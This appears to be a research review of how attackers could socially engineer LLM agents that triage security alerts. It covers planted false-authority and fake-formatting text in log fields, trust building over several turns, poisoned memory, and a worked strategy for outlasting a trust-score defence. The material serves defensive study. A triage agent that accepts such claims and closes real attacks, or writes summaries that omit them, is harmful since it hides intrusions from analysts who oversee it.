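# Multi-turn social engineering of AI agents that triage security alerts

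## What a security triage agent does and whose words reach it

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that monitor an organisation's logs and respond to signs of intrusion. The systems raise far more alerts than people can read, so organisations have begun to use triage agents to read them first. A triage agent is a language-model system that reads an alert, may gather evidence about it, and decides whether to close it or escalate it to a human. The agent's verdict is its classification of the alert, usually as benign or malicious.

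Social engineering means getting someone to do something harmful by deceiving them about who is asking or what is happening. The classic target is a person, such as a help-desk clerk who resets a password for a caller posing as an employee. A triage agent can also be a target because it works largely from text, and an attacker can write some of that text. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker starts with harmless or true exchanges that make a later false claim easier to believe, which is known as trust building. The attacker's aim is to get the agent to label a real attack benign and close the alert, which is called suppression.

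No published experiment seems to have tested multi-turn social engineering on a triage agent. The evidence comes from triage models that read planted text and from other kinds of agents that attackers tried to manipulate in conversation. As a baseline, this report first describes how triage agents work and how often they err when nobody is trying to deceive them.

### One alert, from detector to verdict

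Suppose an employee's account signs in from a new country, and a detector compares the sign-in with the account's history. Microsoft describes a detector in Defender for Cloud Apps that fires when activity comes from a location the user has not visited recently or ever. A related Microsoft detector checks whether anyone could have travelled between the locations of two sign-ins in the time available. It learns a new user's habits over the first 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes sooner.

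The alert goes to a security information and event management system (SIEM), which stores the organisation's logs and makes them searchable. It then goes through tier-1 triage, the first stage of review, where someone closes each alert or passes it to more senior staff. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou (2026) describe this job in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, drawing on project researchers' work as entry-level analysts in a university SOC that employs students at tier 1. The analyst claims an alert, reads its details, looks up addresses and domains, pulls logs from several unconnected tools, writes up the findings and decides whether to close or escalate it. For the foreign sign-in, the analyst would check earlier sign-ins, the device, the internet provider, and what the account did next.

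Alerts usually have an innocent explanation. Elastic's *Entra ID Protection*, a guide to one detection rule for user risk (signs that somebody may have taken over an account), lists VPN use and frequent travel among the innocent causes. Microsoft gives the example of an executive on leave on a tropical island who is blocked from the orders app when trying to approve a large order. The detector worked correctly in these cases, since the sign-in really was unusual. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, call such an alert a benign trigger, meaning that the rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity was legitimate in that environment. Security teams tune their rules for broad coverage, so the same common patterns trigger them repeatedly.

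Estimates of the share of alerts that are false alarms vary with the source and how it counts them. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites a rate near 99% from a qualitative study of analysts' views and 40–45% from industry reports. Those figures can't both describe the same thing, and much of the gap probably comes from whether an alert set off by benign activity counts as false.

Logs alone are often not enough to judge an alert. In *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers*, Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026) argue that analysts rely on context that standard tools miss, such as which assets matter to the business and what sort of users it has, and that much of this knowledge is tacit. For the foreign sign-in, the deciding fact may be that the employee is on holiday, and the quickest way to learn that is for someone to say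 so.

### Why a wrong closure costs more than a wrong escalation

If the agent escalates the holiday sign-in, an analyst loses some time. Banstola and colleagues took about 9 to 18 minutes to work through each of eight real tickets by hand. If the agent closes an alert about a thief's sign-in, the alert may get no further review and the thief carries on. Microsoft points out that an analyst can easily reverse a changed alert status, but somebody first has to look at the closed alert.

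Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, turn this asymmetry into a formal objective. Their system maintains a written set of triage instructions, a "skill" $S$, and revises it against analysts' past decisions. It searches for

$$\max_S \ \text{Accuracy}(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Recall}(S) = 1.0$$

where recall is the share of real threats that the agent escalates. One minus recall is the share it wrongly closes. A skill that closes thousands of false alarms and misses a single threat in the data used to develop it fails the test, and if no skill passes, every alert goes back to humans.

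The constraint held in three of four scenarios on later alerts from the same industrial SOC. In the fourth, recall fell to 0.807, so the agent closed about one in five threats. The labels are the analysts' own daily conclusions, so perfect recall means agreement with the analysts, and an attack that fooled them counts as benign.

### How current agents reach a verdict

The simplest design is a single-pass classifier. The model receives the alert record and produces a verdict without searching for more information, so the record is its only source of information about the foreign sign-in.

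Tool-using agents can search the SIEM and other sources before they answer. Many follow the ReAct pattern, in which the model reasons about what to look up, makes a query, reads the result and repeats. Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes a commercial agent that accepts sign-in logs from several identity providers. The agent starts with a quick assessment and stops if the alert looks low-risk. Otherwise it checks addresses and files against threat intelligence, retrieves data on when each entity first appeared, and plans further searches based on what it has found. An investigation takes about 60 seconds on average.

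CORTEX, built by Wei and colleagues, splits the work among several agents, with an orchestrator managing the process. A behaviour-analysis agent sends the alert to one or more of seven workflows. The foreign sign-in might go to the workflows for cloud logins and geographic impossibility. An evidence agent in each workflow runs fixed checks. The geographic one looks for sign-ins more than 500 miles apart with too little time between them for the journey. A reasoning agent then combines the results under a conservative rule that sends the alert to a human if any workflow escalates it.

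Wei and colleagues compared the three designs on investigations from real SOCs. Their main score was F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Precision is the share of flagged alerts that were flagged correctly.

| Design | F1, alerts needing action | F1, alerts not needing action | Median time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass classifier | 0.61 | 0.73 | 28 s |
| One agent with tools | 0.66 | 0.77 | 44.6 s |
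| CORTEX | 0.78 | 0.86 | 152.4 s |

CORTEX does better than the single agent with tools but takes over three times as long. It is harder to tell how many real attacks it would wrongly close, because the main results give no separate recall figure for alerts that needed action. They report a "false-positive rate" that drops from 24.9% to 14.2%, but the paper defines it over wrong *non-actionable* predictions, which sounds more like wrong closures than false alarms.

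Deployed agents also differ in what happens after they reach a verdict. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent resolves an alert by itself when it finds a false alarm, and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it finds an attack. It does this for emails reported by users and, in preview, for some identity and cloud alerts. Google's agent presents a verdict with a confidence level and suggested next steps. The agent that Banstola and colleagues built drafts a report and an analyst makes the final decision, so deceiving the agent accomplishes nothing until the analyst accepts the draft.

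### ALERT-BENCH: how often agents miss attacks with no attacker writing to them

Tsegai and colleagues built a benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, in which the agent has to find its own evidence. They took a public set of recorded enterprise logs with the attack events already marked, replayed four days of it through a live SIEM, and collected the resulting alerts. The agent starts from one alert, can use four kinds of search and a host lookup, and must then decide whether to escalate or dismiss the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 belong to attacks and 1,022 are benign.

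The study compared five ways of organising the reasoning, all on the same model, GPT-4.1:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and answers in one pass.
- ReAct makes up to five, choosing each in light of the last.
- Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict.
- Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) writes itself checking questions and answers them before revising.

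All five did badly. Direct-Prompt, the cheapest, had the best F1 (0.744) but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. ReAct and Self-Refine each dismissed about half, Self-Consistency 54.2% and CoVe 70.2%. The agents made these mistakes without anyone planting false claims. Any suppression rate from an attack experiment needs a baseline like this for comparison, or ordinary mistakes will be attributed to the attacker.

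The transcripts give some idea of what went wrong. When none of its searches returned a record, ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, against 30.3% when at least one search found something. An empty result shows only that one search found nothing, but the agents tended to treat it as grounds for closing the alert. The review stages in Self-Refine and CoVe made the verdicts less accurate overall. Self-Refine's corrected 16 wrong verdicts and changed 79 right ones to wrong, while CoVe's corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong. The agents also searched no harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, although nobody checks dismissals.

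Tsegai and colleagues designed a multi-agent alternative, AIDA, to address these failures. A Strategist gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, an Adversary challenges it without seeing the Strategist's private reasoning, and a Judge decides. The Judge can dismiss an alert only with positive evidence of an innocent cause or after an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attacks and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

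The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time to close an alert, and was right every time. In one case, the Strategist proposed with 0.95 confidence to escalate seven successful mail logins within three minutes. The Adversary replied that a mail client reconnecting would look the same, and the Judge closed the alert. Nobody was lying to the Judge in these cases, though, and a rule that favors closing alerts when there is positive evidence of innocence gives attackers a reason to fake that evidence.

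The exact rates may not hold for other models or networks. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a newer model might well miss fewer attacks. The sample is also lopsided, because two web-server rules account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have beaten AIDA, catching 220 attacks to AIDA's 218 with no false alarms. That filter could only be written in hindsight, and it would fail on a network where broken links trigger the same rules. Still, its success here suggests that the 3.1% miss rate is a poor guide to other networks. On a second scenario from the same family of datasets, AIDA's recall was 0.950, but that scenario had only about 20 attack alerts.

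ALERT-BENCH also contains no conversation, and its agents read only machine records. Tsegai and colleagues suggest adding account roles, approved maintenance and change records, many of them written by people, because some events stay ambiguous without this information.

### Whose words reach the agent

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction or as authoritative, although its author has no authority. It overlaps with social engineering. A log field containing an order to close the alert is prompt injection. Falsely telling the agent that a user is on a business trip is social engineering. That message contains no order, and it can work even on an agent that follows instructions perfectly. Wei and colleagues say CORTEX can be sensitive to prompt injection, and leave red-team benchmarks to future work.

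Input provenance is a record of who or what produced each piece of input and whether the system authenticated that source. Authentication establishes which account or machine sent something, but does not establish whether the content is true. The table describes input provenance for the seven main channels, though the details vary between organisations.

| Channel | Who can write to it | What authentication usually covers |
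|---|---|---|
| Log fields | Anyone whose activity the system logs, outsiders included | The machine that made the record; nobody vouches for text the visitor supplied |
| Reported emails | Any sender | The employee who reported the email; for the sender, at most the sending domain |
| Ticket comments | Analysts, help-desk staff, connected software, sometimes employees | The commenter's login, less if the system turns emails into comments |
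| Analyst chat | SOC staff with access to the agent | The analyst's login and role |
| Reply to "was this you?" | Whoever controls the account or phone that gets the question | The account, which may be the one under suspicion |
| Other agents' messages | Other parts of the system | The component, but not the outside text it passes on |
| Notes on past cases | Authorised analysts, or a process that learns from their decisions | The analyst's role, but not the claim behind the note |

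Outsiders have the most freedom in log fields. In their instructions to AIDA's Strategist, Tsegai and colleagues warn that for scans and one-step events, the alert's own content, such as the requested path or the name the visitor's software gives itself, is often the only signal. The visitor chooses both, so the suspect has written much of the evidence in these alerts. Researchers have planted false claims in such fields to see how they affect the verdict. When a user reports an email, the suspect's prose is itself the object of the investigation. Microsoft's phishing triage agent evaluates the message's meaning and apparent intent as well as its links and files.

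Tickets combine information from different sources. Banstola and colleagues' agent loads whole tickets from commercial ticketing software, while Google's retrieves the tags and priority of the case an alert belongs to. An analyst may well write in a comment that the user says she is travelling. Even though the comment comes from the analyst's genuine login, the claim is only as reliable as what the analyst heard.

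Analysts' chat messages carry more authority. In the university system, analysts can use the chat window to correct the agent, add context, and rewrite its standing instructions. Microsoft also offers an investigation agent that analysts can question. To get a message into the chat, an outsider would need a stolen analyst account or an analyst willing to repeat what the outsider told them.

The employee's reply is the difficult input because an attacker may have written it. When an administrator signs in from an unusual place, Microsoft advises analysts to confirm that the sign-in was legitimate, and the obvious way is to ask the administrator. If the question goes to a mailbox or chat account that may be compromised, an intruder may answer. Asking out of band, through a channel the suspected attacker does not control, avoids this problem, but its value as a defence also depends on many other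 factors.

Messages between agents can spread mistakes, even though they look internal and therefore safe. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which several task agents share one short-term memory. Tsegai and colleagues cite research in which agents conformed to each other's earlier answers and early mistakes spread through the shared state. For this reason, AIDA hides the Strategist's reasoning from the Adversary, but both still read the same evidence, including anything an outsider wrote in it.

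Notes on past cases last longest. CORTEX handles each alert in a fresh session, so nothing carries over from one alert to the next. The university agent's chat keeps the conversation while the analyst refines the investigation. Microsoft's triage agent stores lessons from analysts' feedback. In Microsoft's example, an analyst tells the agent that emails from a certain domain come from the company's HR training vendor and should not be flagged as phishing unless a link leads to malware. The agent then applies this to later emails. To guard against poisoned memory, an administrator decides who may give such feedback and can edit or delete stored feedback. REFINE distils its instructions from recent analyst decisions, so it doesn't need an analyst to write such a note. If a false story persuaded an analyst to close an alert, the agent can learn from that closure.

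## How trust built over several turns could change a verdict: the reasoning

An attacker can tell a triage agent a false story in one message or in pieces. Researchers use "multi-turn" for almost any attack that works in pieces, though the pieces can arrive in very different ways. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026), which proposes a defence for government chatbots, applies the label both to slowly escalating conversations and to false documents planted in a knowledge base. At least four attacks on a triage agent could be called multi-turn, and each requires the attacker to control something different.

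### What the attacker has to control

In the foreign sign-in example, a thief who controls the account can answer the agent's question to the employee, and then any follow-up. This attack through one retained conversation requires the thief to hold the account for the whole exchange and the agent to run a persistent session, in which it keeps and considers the earlier messages.

One test gives little support to wiping the conversation as a defence. In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) ran a network of twelve agents that wrote event and resource briefings, fed it misleading reports, and then gave the agents the correct information. Agents that kept their earlier dialogue reached the correct, supported decision in 62 of 120 cases, against 57 of 120 for agents that started afresh. That difference is too small to favour either approach. Old messages probably carry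 useful context as well as false claims.

Repeated attempts against fresh sessions don't depend on the agent's memory. If one story fails, the attacker tries another on an agent with no record of the first. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 65% of the time. Experiments on other agents have measured how much retries help, but retrying is riskier against a SOC than against a chatbot, because each failure puts an alert in front of an analyst. An intruder who needs ten suspicious actions to go unnoticed needs the agent to close all ten alerts. Even if each alert had an independent 90% chance of being closed, that would happen only about 35% of the time. Retries mainly suit an attacker who can set off alerts from accounts they are willing to lose and can find out which alerts the agent closed.

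An attacker can spread claims over several log events or tickets without conversing with the agent. The attacker needs to write in several places, and the agent has to gather those records into the same investigation. The attacker usually can't see the agent's searches and must guess what it will retrieve, although a search on an account name would return most records tied to that account. Other people and agents can also repeat the claims. In an example from Boots, a legitimate researcher summarises a misleading report from a shared repository, and a publisher then works it into another document. A later reader finds three documents that all rest on one assertion.

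An attacker needs to get a false precedent into case notes or memory only once, and can then leave. A precedent also has an advantage over a fresh claim because it looks like something the organisation has already decided. The hard part is getting the agent or an analyst to record the false precedent, and some agents make this easier by maintaining their own memory. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers probed general-purpose assistants for two weeks. The assistants could edit their own memory files and operating instructions during a conversation, and the software reloaded the instructions into the model's context on every turn. Anyone who could talk to a triage agent built this way might be able to change how it handled later alerts.

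An attacker can combine these, since winning one conversation can leave a precedent for later alerts.

### How an attacker earns trust

"Trust" here means only that the agent gives someone's claims more weight. Boots takes candidate social cues from research on human persuasion but does not assume that agents feel trust or obligation. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, suggests that the cues might work anyway because models become susceptible to social pressure through human-written training text, and later training reinforces their tendency to be helpful. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show which cues work on which models.

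The most familiar way to gain trust is to claim authority. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which classifies how agents sway one another, includes both citing credible experts and presenting a request as backed by legitimate higher-level rules. In a SOC, an attacker might claim that the security team had approved the activity. Boots connects authority to research on source credibility that goes back to 1951, and separates three questions that tend to get confused when someone claims a role: who is speaking, whether the evidence supports what they say, and whether they have permission to approve the action. For example, an employee can explain a sign-in correctly without having permission to close the alert.

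The label on a source seems to affect models. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) ran over ten million trials with twelve models, in which an outside source proposed an answer to a problem the model had to solve. Cues about the source changed how far the models moved towards the proposed answer, separately from how plausible they had found it beforehand.

True details that are easy to check can be more dangerous than an impressive job title, because the agent looks them up and finds them correct. A thief who can read an employee's mail may know the manager's name, the laptop model and the date of a real conference, but knowing these details doesn't show who is typing. Boots defines social engineering of agents in a way that allows for accurate statements with false implications. In one example, a service truthfully identifies itself as registered and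 falsely implies that registration lets it approve publications.

Kawada and Kellis give an arithmetic example. A faulty calculator reports 4 × 28 + 15 as 137 instead of 127. A quick check of the last digit works as designed but misses the error, because both numbers end in 7.

Better checks may not be enough either. In Kawada and Kellis's logic problems, models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to judge it still adopted it 93–100% of the time when solving the problem. If triage agents behave this way, an agent could find the flaw in a cover story (an innocent explanation written for it to read) and still close the alert. But those tests used problems with clear right and wrong answers, and nobody seems to have repeated them on security alerts.

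A completed harmless task gives the attacker a record of good conduct. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which classifies attempts to get around models' safety rules, includes appeals to past cooperation that suggest something is owed in return. *Inter-Agent Influence* describes reciprocity more narrowly, as offering a large favour or unrequested help before making a request. It is also reasonable to consider past dealings, because someone who correctly explained three earlier alerts is usually a better source on the fourth. But a patient attacker can set off three harmless alerts in order to explain them correctly. Experiments with conversational agents have measured the effect of a completed harmless task, but not its effect on a SOC verdict.

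An attacker can exploit the agent's own earlier answers by getting it to agree to something minor and then presenting the real request as the same kind of step. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. In experiments by Freedman and Fraser in 1966, people who had agreed to a small request became more willing to agree to a large one. A triage agent might first accept that an employee travels often, then that hotel networks look unusual, and then that this sign-in needs no further checks, even though that conclusion doesn't follow from the first two points.

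*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment with seven persuasion principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. On average, the principles raised models' compliance with objectionable requests from 35.3% to 51.3%, and commitment had the largest effect. This is fairly good evidence that persuasion can change what models do, but weaker evidence about triage. The experiment measured whether a model would do something it ought to refuse, while an attacker needs the triage agent to accept a false account of events. Closing an alert because of a believable story doesn't look like misconduct, so training a model to refuse harmful requests may do little to prevent it.

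Urgency gives the agent a reason to decide before it has finished checking. *Inter-Agent Influence* classes it under scarcity, meaning pressure to act now or lose the chance. A person under time pressure may skip a phone call, but an agent can run another search in seconds, so the message itself would have to discourage further checks, perhaps by making them look harmful to the business. Urgency could also backfire, because security training teaches people to treat it as a warning sign when it is unexplained, and a model that has read the same advice might do likewise.

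### A worked example

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose the agent has examined the foreign sign-in and puts the chance of malice at 60%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. It closes the alert if it reaches 70% confidence that the activity is benign. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, says how a claim should change the odds:

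$$\frac{P(\text{benign}\mid\text{claim})}{P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{claim})}=\frac{P(\text{benign})}{P(\text{malicious})}\times\frac{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{benign})}{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{malicious})}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more likely an honest employee is to make the claim than an intruder. The person replying claims to be travelling, to have a new laptop, and to have told the IT department about the trip. The agent wrongly counts each claim as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, so each one doubles the odds that the alert is benign.

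| Claims counted | Odds, benign to malicious | Confidence in benign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 to 1 | 40% |
| 1 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 2.67 to 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 5.33 to 1 | 84% |
| 4 | 10.67 to 1 | 91% |

The second claim is enough to close the alert, and the third brings confidence to 84%. Reaching a 90% threshold would take four claims, and even a 99% threshold would take only eight. A higher threshold doesn't help much if the attacker can produce the extra evidence by typing another sentence.

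The mistake is in the value of 2 to 1. Suppose that 80% of honest employees in this position would say they were travelling and only 40% of intruders would think to say it. The claim would then favour honesty by 2 to 1. But an intruder who knows that the agent asks about travel will say it too. Once intruders make the claim as readily as honest employees do, the ratio is 1 and the claim is not evidence either way. If the same is true of the other claims, the chance of malice stays at 60% after three of them, and further claims would not change it.

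Claims can also lose value without anybody lying, when they share a source. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for reports whose errors follow a normal distribution and have correlation $\rho$ with each other. In that case, $k$ reports are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Verbatim copies have a correlation of 1, so any number of them is worth a single report. For yes-or-no reports that are right 65% of the time, Shao and colleagues calculated exactly how much three agreeing reports from one source are worth. A claim worth 2 to 1 is right about 67% of the time, which is close enough to use their figures in the example.

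| Correlation between the three reports | Worth in independent reports | Confidence in benign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 84% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 68% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 62% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 57% |

A correlation of only 0.3 is enough to keep the alert open at the 70% threshold. These figures assume the source is honest but sometimes mistaken. If the source is a liar who would make the claims whether or not they were true, the correct figure is still 40%.

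Instructing an agent to count each source once can make its estimates worse when the source's reports contain independent evidence. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on four models, which they had told how reliable and how correlated the reports were. When reports from one source had independent errors, two of the models followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their estimates moved further from the correct answer because they discarded real evidence. For another model, the instruction hurt when the reports were independent and helped when they were copies. Deciding when to use the instruction therefore requires knowing how the reports are related, which a triage agent generally has to work out for itself.

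Real models also depart from Bayes' rule, in ways that cut both ways for the attacker. Kawada and Kellis found that successive pieces of evidence had less effect together than their separate effects would suggest, so three claims might not multiply the odds by eight. On the other hand, the models underweighted their own initial view. In the fitted equation,

$$\text{final log-odds}=w\times\text{initial log-odds}+\text{effect of the evidence}$$

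a Bayesian would have $w=1$, but the models' values on arithmetic problems ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. If a triage agent had a weight of 0.4, an initial 95% suspicion of malice would count as only about 76% once someone offered an alternative. The weight was also lower when the proposed answer came as a tool's output than when a user stated it. That could matter for planted log entries, which reach an agent as the results of its own searches.

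It is unclear how much the number of apparent sources matters in practice. In Boots's experiment, agents read three reports making the same false claim, either all from one publisher or from several publishers relying on the same assertion. They wrongly marked the claim as verified in 45 of 60 cases with one publisher and 47 of 60 with several, with no clear difference in a statistical test. But one publisher fooled the agents so often that there was little room for more publishers to raise the error rate. On one of the two tasks, it was 100% either way. The agents all ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model, and a larger one might make fewer errors. For this model, at least, failing to check the original assertion was a bigger problem than being swayed by the number of publishers.

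### CivicShield's trust score

Another approach is to judge the speaker by conduct over the whole conversation. Patil's CivicShield gives each user a trust score that rises slowly on harmless turns and falls quickly when a detector finds signs of manipulation. The score after turn $t$ is

$$\tau(t+1)=\text{clamp}\big(\tau(t)+\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[B(t)]-\beta\,g(a(t))\,\mathbb{1}[A(t)],\;0,\;\tau_{max}\big)$$

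where $B(t)$ is a harmless turn, $A(t)$ is a turn with signs of an attack, and $g$ increases the penalty for stronger signs. The clamp keeps the score between 0 and its maximum. In Patil's simulation, the maximum is 4, a harmless turn adds 0.5 and a detected attack subtracts 2.

Under the convergence theorem, an attacker's expected score falls to 0 and an honest user's rises to the maximum if the detector flags fewer than $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ of harmless turns and misses fewer than $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ of hostile ones. With the simulation's values, these limits are 20% and 80%. The second looks generous, since a detector could miss three hostile turns in four and the attacker's expected score would still fall.

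However, the proof assumes that every turn of an attack is hostile "with probability 1", on the grounds that the attacker controls the input. Trust building breaks that assumption. Let $h$ be the share of the attacker's turns that are hostile, and suppose the detector never makes a mistake. Away from the limits of the scale, the average change in the score per turn is

$$0.5(1-h)-2h$$

which is positive whenever $h$ is below 0.2. An attacker who behaves well in more than four turns out of five gains trust on average, even though the detector catches every hostile turn. Eight harmless turns take the score from 0 to its maximum. If a false claim on the ninth closes the alert, a penalty afterwards comes too late.

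The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who spends most of the conversation being helpful, whether or not the attacker's harmless messages count as hostile. If they do count, because they are part of an attack, the detector misses them. When nine turns in ten are harmless, that puts the miss rate at around 90%, above the theorem's 80% limit.

Patil does consider trust building in a second theorem, the "attacker's dilemma". It splits an attack into a harmless phase that raises the score and a hostile phase that spends it, and limits the total number of turns to

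$$T^*\le\frac{\tau_{max}}{\beta(1-p_{fn})-\alpha}+\frac{\tau_{max}}{\alpha(1-p_{fp})}$$

where $p_{fn}$ is the share of hostile turns that the detector misses and $p_{fp}$ the share of harmless turns that it wrongly flags. With a perfect detector and the simulation's values, the limit is about 11 turns. Eight harmless turns and one decisive lie fit comfortably within it. The derivation also has a gap: it works out the minimum number of turns needed to build trust and then uses that number as a maximum. Nothing in the model stops an attacker from staying harmless for a hundred turns.

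Patil acknowledges part of the problem, noting that the theorem assumes a fixed strategy and that the best strategy for an attacker who adapts remains an open question. The paper's discussion of limitations describes a 30-turn attack, with harmless questions for ten turns, a gradual shift over the next fifteen, and the real request in the last five. Patil calls this "the framework's most challenging threat scenario", and it is far longer than the theorem's limit for the same settings.

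Against such an attacker, CivicShield relies on other layers that check for changes of topic, unusual patterns and accumulated risk. Patil describes the risk score as building up "without decay", but in the simulation it falls by 0.03 after each clearly harmless turn. This again helps a patient attacker, who can cancel 0.3 of the score with ten such turns. The threshold for closer monitoring is 0.5.

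The simulation's results look much better than this analysis suggests. CivicShield detected all 40 of the escalating conversations and all 30 of the slower ones, and the attackers' average trust scores ended at 0.03 and 0.28, against 3.89 for honest users. But Patil wrote those attacks, and they drifted towards the subjects the detector looks for. The detector's main component compares each message with 15 reference sentences about hacking, exploitation, prompt injection and data theft. On a public set of harmful requests, CivicShield caught all ten about malware and hacking but only four of ten about fraud and deception. In the slower conversations, it detected the attacks when security vocabulary became dense enough. Many honest messages in a SOC contain such vocabulary, but a false claim about a business trip does not.

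## Experiments that place false claims in the evidence a triage model reads

The experiments in this section plant text in the logs, tickets or emails that triage models and other security agents read, without any conversation between the attacker and the agent. The results show how far an unverified claim can move a verdict on its own. A multi-turn attack would have to be more effective than planted text to be worth the extra effort.

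### False authority in a log record

Pandey and Bhujang (2026) ran the simplest test in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. They generated synthetic logs of web and network activity, with fields and attack types modelled on two public intrusion datasets. The attacks included database injection, the use of stolen passwords and data smuggled out through domain lookups. In each condition, the model read 200 records, 120 of them malicious. A program planted text in one field of each malicious record, chosen at random from the fields an outsider can write to, such as the browser name sent with a web request or the username typed at a login page.

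The model was OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, and it either labelled the record, summarised it or recommended a response. Pandey and Bhujang tried four kinds of planted text:

- a plain order to disregard earlier instructions and treat the record as benign
- a false claim of authority, supposedly from a SOC administrator or team lead who has cleared the activity
- an imitation of trusted formatting, so that the record seems to end and an official finding seems to follow
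- an order made to look like encoded data

With no defence, the prompt gave the model a role and nothing more. These are the shares of attacks for which the planted text worked:

| Planted text | Attack labelled benign | Summary corrupted | Unsafe recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain order | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Imitated formatting | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Fake encoding | 0% | 0% | 0% |

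The 68% is 82 of 120 attacks, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The main results lack a proper baseline because they include no run on the same attacks without planted text, but the runs with plain orders and fake encoding can substitute for one. The model labelled none of those 240 attacks benign, so it could evidently recognise the attacks, and the false authority probably caused nearly all of the 68%.

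This result is striking because the database injection attempt was visible in the record the model was judging, whereas the ALERT-BENCH agents had to search for evidence. Nothing supported the claim of authority, and it appeared in the browser's name, where an administrator would be unlikely to leave a note.

The failure of plain orders matters because tests of prompt injection often start with them. Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a simulated analyst, a program with success rates calibrated to earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that plain orders would suppress 92% of attacks, but the real model's rate was 0%, so results from older models were a poor guide to this one.

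The same caution applies to the 68%, which comes from one small model released in 2024, reading synthetic records. The model had no tools, so it couldn't check whether the administrator existed or had approved anything. Pandey and Bhujang did not test attacks over several turns. The simple defences they tested lowered the success rates, but some attacks still worked.

### Why summaries fail differently from labels

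Imitated formatting changed only 17% of the labels but corrupted 96% of the summaries. The difference between the two tasks may explain this, although the experiment didn't test this directly. A model that labels a record chooses among a few words, and an obvious attack is strong evidence against "benign". A model that summarises a record also chooses which details to include and how serious to make the activity sound. Good summaries normally include official findings, so the model may repeat a false claim that looks like one.

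Pandey and Bhujang counted a summary as corrupted if it followed the planted instruction, left out the attack or ended in a benign judgement that the log contradicted. By their count, none of the undefended summaries with imitated formatting carried an explicit benign label, so a monitoring system that looked only for such labels would have missed all of them. But the 0% figure may depend on a narrow definition of an explicit label. In the one sample output they describe, the model described a database injection as routine traffic and added that it had been classified as benign, which most readers would take as an explicit label.

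Leaving the decision to an analyst also gives less protection when the agent's summary is corrupted. If the agent's draft in the university SOC left out an attack, the analyst would have to go back to the raw logs to discover it, which is the work the draft was meant to save.

Newer models seem to show the opposite pattern. In *StateFence*, Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) planted text in the alerts, logs, tickets, retrieved documents and stored notes given to four models. Without a defence, the models failed on 8–23% of the summaries and gave the wrong severity label in 27–56% of the triage cases. But much of this reversal could come from the scoring. A summary passed if it covered half of the expected points without relying on the planted instruction, while a label had to match exactly, so "high" instead of "critical" was a failure. In a separate check, requiring 60% of the expected points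 instead of 40% cut the success rate of undefended summaries from 82.8% to 70.3%. Pandey and Bhujang scored summaries more strictly, since a softened description could fail. The two studies don't establish that either task is safer.

### What a triage model loses with nobody lying to it

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested triage as the last stage of a whole detection system. He built a simulated company with 200 people, 343 devices and 23 services, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. Its 35 log sources produce about 415,000 events a day. The simulator injects 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as an engineer using emergency access during a real incident.

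Detectors score the events, and a fusion stage combines weak signals about the same person, device or service into an alert. The triage model receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and context such as the person's role, usual hours and on-call status. Its instructions are to treat every field as untrusted data. If it answers "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the system closes the alert.

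In the main test, the fusion stage detected 39 of 73 attacks. Canale counted an attack as lost if the model's closures left no alerts from that attack for an analyst.

| Triage | False alarms per day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 9 of 39 |

The two models without tools removed about 90% of the false alarms but also 31–44% of the detected attacks. This test had no planted false claims, so these losses are a baseline of ordinary mistakes. They are far larger than the near-zero baseline implied by Pandey and Bhujang's results, probably because Canale's attackers use valid accounts and legitimate tools, and an engineer's emergency access, for example, looks much the same whether or not the emergency is real.

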